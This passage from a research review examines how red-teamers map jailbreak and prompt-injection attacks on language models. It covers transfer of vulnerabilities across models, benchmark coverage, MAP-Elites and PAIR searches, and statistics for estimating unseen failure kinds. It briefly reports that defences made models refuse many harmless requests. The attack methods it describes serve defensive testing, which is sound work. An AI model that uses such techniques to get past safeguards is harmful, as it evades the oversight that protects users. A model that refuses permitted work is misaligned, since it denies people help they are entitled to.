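All 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety data, but models from different companies, or successive releases, are unlikely to share safety data. Chang and colleagues therefore retrained some of the base models with other public safety data. The table gives the results for one data recipe.

| Comparison | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
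| Same run, same safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Different runs, same safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same run, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different runs, different safety data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Changing the safety data altered the profiles more than changing the pretraining run did. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they limit their main conclusion to models with the same safety training. Almost all of the drop in similarity came from the WildJailbreak prompts, which may be because only the original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak. On the HarmBench prompts, models from the same run with different safety data were still more alike than models from different runs with the same safety data. A developer who changes the safety data should probably start by retesting the kinds of attack that the old or new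 examples cover.

The fingerprints also became weaker. The method still matched all 12 retrained models to their pretraining runs when it used all the prompts, though by small margins, but it succeeded only 14% of the time with 50 prompts.

Models that score alike can diverge after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total. After identical instruction training, which included examples of refusals, the versions scored within about one percentage point of one another on refusal, capability and instruction following. They then trained the versions further on general preferences between answers. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the version whose pretraining had ended on ordinary web text and by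 24.0 points in the one whose pretraining had ended on text about safety.

The safety text had this effect only if it came last, and the effect almost disappeared when the final text made up a much smaller share of pretraining. Lu and colleagues measured overall refusal, so their results do not show whether the versions also failed on different prompts. Still, two models with the same test scores today may need separate maps after the next update.

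### Evidence from larger models

The largest models in the study by Chang and colleagues have one billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. The gap between sharing a run and sharing only a data recipe was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. With their second judge, the gap was smallest at 150 million instead, so the results show no clear trend that could be extended to larger models. Repeating the experiment at a larger scale would take a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues cite a team that pretrained ten models of seven billion parameters, using about 15,000 hours of processor time for each.

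Their main judge also mistakes many refusals for compliance. Its labels gave an average vulnerability of 52.8%, but the estimate after a human check was 27.8%. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, agreement was still 0.156 higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs.

No one appears to have compared repeated pretraining runs of a large model in this way, but studies have compared different large models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts.

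To measure how similar two models are, they built a network for each model, linking each of 10,000 harmless prompts to the 100 prompts with the most similar activations. The similarity score is the number of links that appear in both networks divided by the number that appear in either. If every prompt has 40 of its 100 neighbours in common across the two networks, the score is 40/160, or 0.25.

Angell and colleagues then checked how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. Prediction was never poor between very similar models but varied between dissimilar ones. Similarity and prediction were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but this group has only six models, three of them versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The researchers did not subtract template strength or request difficulty in this test,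 so their results support reusing a list of strong attacks on a similar model but don't show that particular edges would hold.

*One Leak Away* (2025) likewise found that models fine-tuned from a public base model inherit some of its weaknesses to jailbreaks.

For leading commercial models, the best evidence concerns prompt injection, not jailbreaks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, though they may look more general than they are, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on the next. The organizers also published 95 attacks that succeeded against the open model Qwen but did not transfer to any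 closed model. They released these as examples of failed transfer, so the 95 attacks can't be used to estimate how often attacks transfer. The results fit a pattern in which general strategies transfer more often than exact texts.

### Maps with models as nodes

Another approach to reuse is to map the models themselves and borrow results from the nearest tested model. Such a map can be accurate but of little help, as the 150 models of Chang and colleagues show. With a cut-off of 0.9, their network would consist of 75 separate pairs. It would perfectly identify which models came from the same run, but a model from a new run would have no neighbours to borrow results from.

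Helm and colleagues, in their May 2026 paper, placed models on a continuous map instead. Their 82 models came from 24 providers, and the 2,622 test prompts were the final messages of longer attack conversations. They turned each response into an embedding and calculated the distance between two models as

D = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_m²)/m)

where d₁ to d_m are the distances between the two models' average responses to each of m prompts. If two models' responses differ by 3 on one prompt and 4 on another, D is √(25/2), or about 3.5. A standard method called multidimensional scaling then gives each model a position, usually in eight dimensions, that keeps these distances as close to their original values as possible.

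Maps based on responses to harmless prompts predicted attack success rates about as well as maps based on responses to a typical category of harmful prompts. The maps therefore seem to reflect how a model generally answers more than its specific weaknesses.

The researchers also tested 100 versions of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, that differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. The attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. The score for finding the most susceptible versions was 0.86 with 50 prompts and 0.62 with five. For the models from different providers, it was 0.94 with 50 prompts. A developer can greatly change how often a model fails without changing its weights, so a map should record the system prompt as well as the model.

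The 82 models did not fall into clear groups. The best division had three clusters, of 67, 12 and 3 models, and a silhouette score of 0.25. Silhouette scores are near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones.

The map was still useful for choosing defences. When refusal examples were placed before each prompt, those chosen for one model worked less well on models farther away on the map. Choosing among examples optimized for only three representative models achieved 93% to 99% of the reduction possible with examples optimized for 23 models. But these defences also made models refuse harmless requests. Under one judge, the share they answered fell from 73% to 41%.

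Helm and colleagues predict only overall success rates, so two models could be close together on their map but vulnerable to different prompts. The identical training runs show that this can happen even when the models learned from the same data.

### Which parts can be reused

Taxonomy labels and edges based on wording depend only on the attack texts, so they stay the same for every model. Estimates of template strength from one model can serve as a starting point for another. After correction for noise, the rankings of the 91 templates had a correlation of 0.741 between runs of the same data recipe and 0.713 between runs of different recipes. These correlations are high enough to decide which attacks to try first, but not to choose the best of several similar ones.

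Co-success edges and the communities built from them need new measurements for each model. So do the links between strategies and responses in a system such as STAR-Teaming, because they describe one model's answers. A new pretraining run or new safety data is a good reason to measure again, and a new system prompt may be too.

A developer could first check the map on a small sample, for example by testing 50 prompts 20 times each. This takes 1,000 responses, compared with 64,240 for the full set of Chang and colleagues. The prompts should cover every kind of attack, since changing the safety data can affect one kind much more than another. A low correlation with the old profile would show that the map is out of date. A high correlation would be less informative, because models from different runs correlated at 0.772 on the HarmBench prompts, while the part that matters for edges correlated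 at only 0.421.

If a map is meant to cover several models, it would be better to test more than one from the start and keep the edges that recur. Chang and colleagues estimate that one model's profile represents its data recipe with a reliability of 0.759, and that averaging models from three pretraining runs raises this to 0.904. Most developers can't afford to pretrain a large model three times, but they could test several existing models and record which ones support each edge.

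## Can a map show what testing has missed?

Coverage is the share of a defined space of attacks that testing has reached, so anyone who reports a coverage figure has to choose a denominator. Researchers have used the cells of a taxonomy, the cells of a grid over measured features of prompts, the requests in a test set, and statistical estimates of how many kinds of failure exist. The same tests can have high coverage by one of these measures and low coverage by another.

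### Cells in a taxonomy

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the range of published attacks the main public benchmarks test. They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers dated 2023 to early 2026. Many mentions were of the same attack under different names. For example, GCG, an automated search method, had 29 names across 376 papers. After merging such names, they had 2,521 groups of attacks, which they sorted into a taxonomy with 507 leaves.

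They also placed every leaf in a matrix. The rows are the attacker's aims, and the columns are the ways an attack gets around a defence. Each number below is a count of leaves, and an asterisk marks a cell that at least one of six benchmarks tests.

| Aim | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images or sound | Instructions in outside data | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
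| Bypass safety training | 78* | 108* | 125* | 53* | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45* | 0 |
| Extract private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0* | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench tests four cells in the top row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which place hostile instructions in the data that AI agents read, test the same two cells further down. Together the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%). Three other benchmarks add no new cells.

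None of the six covers attacks that disrupt a service. Published attacks of this kind have made models produce up to 46 times as much reasoning text while still answering correctly. A judge that reads only the answers would miss this, so a benchmark for such attacks would also have to record cost and time. A network built from compliance rates would miss these attacks too.

The 25% figure comes from counting cells. The same benchmarks reach three of the four rows (75%), and the cells they test contain 409 of the 507 leaves (81%). Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because an area can have many leaves just from being studied a lot. A leaf in a tested cell may also be untested itself. For example, HarmBench has 18 attack methods, and its four cells contain 364 leaves. If each method corresponds to one leaf, HarmBench tests about 5% of them.

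Finer divisions are also harder to apply consistently. Two experts who independently sorted 115 attacks chose the same cell for 86.1% of them but the same leaf for 70.4%. When a second language model re-sorted 200 attacks, it agreed with the original model on the row for 94.5% of them, the cell for 80.5% and the leaf for 63.0%. The extraction step also missed 9 of the 85 attacks that an expert found in a sample of papers, all of them little known. The audit is therefore probably least reliable for rare attacks, which testers are also most likely to have missed.

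The matrix cell for extracting private information through instructions in outside data has no leaves, although two benchmarks test this kind of attack. Iyer and colleagues describe the empty cell as a gap in the papers they collected, but InjecAgent alone has 544 such tests. An empty cell can therefore result from how people collected and sorted the attacks.

The taxonomy also includes 106 leaves that no collected paper mentions, such as messages hidden in sound and instructions placed in calendar invitations. The researchers added them from the wider security literature or by reasoning about possible threats. A network of the 2,521 groups would have no nodes for these leaves, though the taxonomy is also limited to attacks that somebody has thought of.

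### Cells in a grid

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines the space by how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority its writer claims, rather than by named categories. A language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both features. Dividing each scale into 25 steps gives 625 cells. A search program called MAP-Elites varies existing prompts and, for each cell, keeps the one that produces the most harmful response. Two other language models judge the responses for ten categories of harm, and the highest category score becomes the score for the cell. A cell counts as a failure niche if its score is above 0.5.

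The researchers compared MAP-Elites with other methods, giving each 15,000 queries. One was PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target model's answers. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, PAIR filled 63.2% of the cells and found 73 failure niches, while MAP-Elites filled 36.3% and found 146. A tester who chose between them by coverage would pick PAIR, even though it found half as many failure niches.

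*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports full coverage for the same model. Its space has only six broad categories, such as data theft and misuse of tools, and a category counts as covered once one prompt in it scores above a threshold.

| Search on GPT-OSS-20B | Space | Share covered | Failures found |
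|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 625 cells | 63.2% | 73 cells |
| MAP-Elites | 625 cells | 36.3% | 146 cells |
| Wei and colleagues | 6 categories | 100% | 47 vulnerabilities |

An empty cell in the grid is not necessarily safe. PAIR filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites 227, so at least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty can hold a prompt. Treating empty cells as safe can also distort the results of a defence. When Munshi and colleagues protected the older model Llama-3-8B with a program that rewrites prompts, the share of filled cells that were failures fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%. But the search filled 18.7% of the grid, down from 63.0%, so the number of failing cells fell from 370 to about 107. The grid alone doesn't show how many of the newly empty cells became safe and how many the search failed to reach.

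On GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, MAP-Elites filled 72.3% of the cells and found no failures. The lack of failures depends on the threshold. The cells had an average score of 0.47 and a maximum of exactly 0.50, so at least 40% of them scored above 0.45. That maximum may come from the scoring method. The study's settings appear to weight the judges' yes-or-no votes and their probabilities equally. If so, a response that neither judge called unsafe could not score above 0.5.

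Some of the study's other figures need checking. For example, GCG supposedly found 173 failing cells on Llama-3-8B, although it filled only 45 cells, or 7.2% of the grid.

The grid hides any difference that its axes don't measure. A plain request and the same request in a rare language could fall in the same cell, and the grid would keep only the one with the higher score. Each cell takes the highest score over ten categories of harm, so one where the model fails only for fraud looks the same as one where it fails for fraud and malware. The grid leaves out conversations with several messages. Adding a third axis with 25 steps would create 15,625 cells, more than the 15,000 queries could fill even if each reached a new one. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions lose information and say the method extends to more.

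### Requests that any variant breaks

Many attacks have settings that a tester can vary, such as the persona or the number of rounds of rewriting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that reporting only the best setting understates how many requests an attacker can get answered. They propose a measure called Union Coverage:

UC = |∪ S(v)| / |P|

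P is the set of harmful requests, and S(v) is the set of requests on which variant v succeeds. The union is over all tested variants, and vertical bars denote the number of requests in a set. Suppose a tester tries three variants on ten requests. Variant A succeeds on requests 1 to 5, variant B on 4 to 7, and variant C on 5 and 8. Variant A has the highest success rate, 50%, but together the variants succeed on requests 1 to 8, so Union Coverage is 80%.

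The difference between the best single variant of an attack and all its variants together was large in tests of small open models on 100 HarmBench requests. On Mistral 7B, the best of three versions of PAIR succeeded on 69% of the requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. For an attack that encodes the request, the best of 36 variants succeeded on 81%, and at least one succeeded on 100%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the same 36 variants succeeded on 17%, and at least one succeeded on 43%.

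Part of the difference comes from trying more often. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 36 variants succeeded 2.69% of the time on average. If every variant had this chance on every request, at least one would succeed on about 63% of requests. The actual figure was lower, at 43%, probably because the successes were concentrated on certain requests. A high combined success rate is therefore not enough to show that the variants exploit different weaknesses. A useful comparison would be to run the best variant 36 times on each request.

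Union Coverage also measures how exposed the model is more than how completely it has been tested. Once it reaches 100%, as it did on Mistral 7B, it can't rise further, even if someone discovers a new kind of attack.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how often they have seen the others. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to software testing, and they also work for attacks. Suppose a red team records 200 successful attacks and sorts them into 30 kinds. Twelve kinds appear once and six appear twice.

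The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen only once by the number of findings, which gives 12/200 = 6%. This works because 12 of the 200 findings are the only ones of their kind, so 6% of the findings would have been new if they had come last. The chance falls as the team finds more kinds, so the next 50 findings should include at most about three new kinds on average.

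The Chao1 estimate concerns the total number of kinds:

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

S is the number of kinds seen, n is the number of findings, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. The example gives 30 + 0.995 × 144/12, or about 42, so at least about 12 kinds remain unseen.

This estimate is a minimum because kinds differ in how common they are. If a kind turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size, its chances of appearing zero, one and two times are approximately e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Adding these up over all kinds gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, where f₀ is the number of unseen kinds. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two are equal only if every kind is equally common. Many very rare kinds could therefore exist without raising the estimate much.

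*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes the Good–Toulmin estimate, which predicts how many new kinds would appear in a given number of further findings.

All such estimates depend on what counts as a kind. If three of the twelve kinds seen once were actually common attacks under unfamiliar names, the team would have 27 kinds, nine of them seen once. The chance of a new kind would fall to 4.5%, and the estimated number of unseen kinds would fall from 12 to about 7. Names that cover too much make the estimates too low. In the taxonomy of Iyer and colleagues, 60 leaves each contain at least ten different techniques, and counting each of these leaves as one kind could hide many techniques that testers have seen only once.

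### Deciding when to stop

A developer who recalculates the Good–Turing estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

The method resembles a betting game. Suppose the developer wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. In a simple version, an imaginary gambler starts with $1. Each test without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and each test with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance is 10%, the gambler breaks even on average (0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1), and if it is higher, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most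 5%, so a developer who sees the gambler reach $20 can stop testing with 95% confidence. This takes 32 tests if none reveals a new kind of failure, and each new kind adds about 25 more. Li and colleagues improve on this by averaging over many sizes of bet and many starting points, so that the discoveries common early in testing reduce the gambler's money less.

The method was tested on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure.

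The guarantee holds if the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks users will bring. Testers can sample some types of task more or less often than users bring them, but only if the difference is known and limited. For instance, if they draw one type twice as often, they can give each new failure of that type half the weight. A red team usually can't make this correction, because nobody knows how often real attackers will use each kind of attack.

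### When attackers adapt

People who find an attack that works tend to try variations of it. Suppose the red team with 200 findings goes on to produce 800 successful variations of its most common kind. It has explored nothing new, and the number of kinds seen once is still 12, but the Good–Turing estimate falls from 6% to 1.2% (12/1,000). Searching for variety raises the estimate. If a program throws away every finding that resembles an earlier one, each kind appears once and the estimate is 100%. Wei and colleagues' search discards redundant prompts and pushes for findings in every category, so applying the formulas to its results without a correction would be wrong.

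Adaptive testing can also make the Chao1 estimate too high. In one of Böhme's examples, a fuzzer, which is a program that tests software with automatically generated inputs, ran on an image library. After 12 hours, it had followed 4,944 different paths through the code, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The 12-hour estimate should have been a minimum but was nearly 1,000 too high, probably because the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones. Adaptation also explains why the share of program statements reached jumped to 83.3% after 15 minutes, when the forecast was 71.7%. Most of the other forecasts in this example were within a percentage point.

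The estimates also apply only to what the testers can produce. Böhme limits the claims to inputs that the fuzzer could generate. For a red team that writes single messages in English, the 12 missing kinds would all be single-message English attacks, and the estimate would not include attacks that use images or long conversations.

Published attacks are not a random sample either. In Iyer and colleagues' collection, the share of mentions that papers presented as new attacks rose from 14.7% in the second half of 2024 to 20.4% in the first half of 2026. This suggests that discovery has not slowed, but researchers have a strong incentive to publish something new.

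Comparing two independent collections is another way to estimate what is missing. A separate survey cited 26 attack papers that fell within the scope of Iyer and colleagues' source database, which contained 8 of them. If the survey had chosen its papers at random, the database's 932 papers would be about 31% of all such papers, implying a total of about 3,000 (932 × 26/8). But the survey concentrates on AI agents, so its selection was not random. The taxonomy already included every technique from the 18 missing papers, so a collection can lack most of the papers and still cover most of the techniques.

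There may also be no fixed total. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that software vulnerabilities are in practice unlimited. Spring starts from a theorem that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do, so a complete list of vulnerabilities is impossible. What counts as a vulnerability also depends on security policies, which differ between organizations and change over time. Spring recommends relying more on quick repairs and resilient systems.

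The theorem doesn't transfer directly to a language model with a limited input length, because the number of possible inputs is finite. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to check. If the number of weaknesses is effectively unlimited, the share that testers have found has little meaning. The chance that the next finding will be new is still well defined, and it can become small even if the number of possible kinds is unlimited. Good–Turing is therefore a better guide than Chao1 for deciding whether to continue testing, provided the sampling is suitable.

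### What a clean result can establish

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much testers can conclude when they find nothing. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful responses, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful responses is below 0.57%. A test of this size is useful for detecting common failures, but a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would still pass it 59.4% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 2,995 prompts.

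These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts made from the same template are not. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With about 13 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,212 HarmBench prompts that Chang and colleagues used would be equivalent to about 540 independent prompts.

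Kaur counts an adaptive campaign, in which each attempt builds on the last, as a single trial. An expert who tries 100 prompts this way has run one trial, and a second requires someone to start again without knowing the results of the first.

How much evidence a failed search provides also depends on how well the search separates acceptable models from unsafe ones. Suppose a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If it instead finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by only a third. Testers can measure part of this by running the search on a model they know has the weakness.

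Clean test results, however many, can't establish an upper limit on the rate of harm in actual use unless the testers can say how the tests relate to that use. The failures might all lie in an area that the tests almost never sample but users often reach. Kaur found that prompts in two major benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, however, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely.

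### Gaps between known attacks

A network can help testers find gaps and repetition among attacks they already know, and so choose a more varied sample. If a developer can test only 131 of the 1,405 prompts in *Do Anything Now* and picks them at random, there is only about a 32% chance of including any prompt from a given community of four. Picking one prompt from each of the 131 communities ensures that every community is included. But those communities are mostly families of similar texts, so the sample may vary less in the weaknesses it tests than in its wording. It would also give rare attacks as much weight as common ones, so the developer could not use it directly to estimate how often attacks succeed in practice.

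Communities could also serve as the clusters for Kaur's correction. A network with co-success edges would group templates that always succeed together, which counting by template treats as independent. The analyst would still have to estimate the correlation inside each community from test results.

A map can also help find redundant tests, though this is possible without a network and sometimes easier. Suppose attack A works on requests 1 to 3 out of ten, attack B on 4 to 6, and attack C on 3 and 4. C adds nothing to Union Coverage once A and B are in the test set. But its correlation with each of them is only about 0.22, so a network with a cut-off of 0.3 would show C as an isolated node and make it look especially valuable. Adding attacks one at a time, always choosing the one that breaks the most new requests, avoids this mistake and needs only the table of results. In the tests by Maple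 and colleagues on Mistral 7B, six of the 36 encoding variants, all sharing one setting, already covered 95 of the 100 requests. Dropping the other 30 could still be a mistake, because co-success patterns can change with a new pretraining run, and a test that is redundant on one model may not be on the next.

Thinly linked regions are harder to interpret. Two communities with ten strategies each can have up to 100 links between them, one for each pair of strategies. Suppose testers have tried only six of these pairs on the same requests, and the strategies in two of the six pairs tend to succeed together. With only two of 100 possible links, the area between the communities would look almost empty, even though a third of the tested pairs are linked. A map meant to reveal gaps therefore has to mark the pairs that nobody has tried.

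Once it does, the links can help researchers decide what to test next. If two templates usually succeed on the same requests and one of them works on a new request, the other is a sensible next test. Researchers would be predicting the result for an empty cell in the table, and they can check the prediction by running the test.

### Attacks that have no node

A network of known attacks has no node for an unknown one, and no calculation on the edges can add it. Service disruption is one example. A network of jailbreaks could include every known strategy and request without showing that attackers might try to run up a developer's costs. Iyer and colleagues identified that gap by asking what attackers might want, which no table of jailbreak results records.

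A network is more useful after somebody has found a new attack. If a successful prompt from a user or a red team has no close neighbours in wording and works on different requests than the known attacks do, it may belong to a new kind. Counting such prompts would give the numbers required for a Good–Turing estimate, if the prompts were suitably sampled. The estimate would then describe how often new kinds of attack are likely to appear, but not what they will be.

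To test whether a map helps people find unknown attacks, researchers could remove every known attack of one kind, build the map from the rest, and give separate teams the same number of tries with the map, with a taxonomy, or with neither. They would then compare how often each team rediscovers the hidden kind. In a more realistic test, they would build the map only from attacks known before a certain month and check whether later discoveries fell in areas shown as gaps on the map. In both tests, the hidden or later attacks would have to differ in substance from those on the map, since finding a reworded copy would prove little.

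The closest evidence comes from a grid used by Munshi and colleagues, not a network. On GPT-OSS-20B, random prompts found 3 failing cells, PAIR found 73 and MAP-Elites, which uses the grid to guide its search, found 146. On Llama-3-8B, the numbers were 30, 291 and 370. A map of where testers have already looked can therefore help a search find more varied failures. But the researchers measured variety on the same grid that guided MAP-Elites, which gave it an advantage over methods that weren't trying to fill the grid. Every failure it found was also, by definition, somewhere on the two axes they had chosen in advance.
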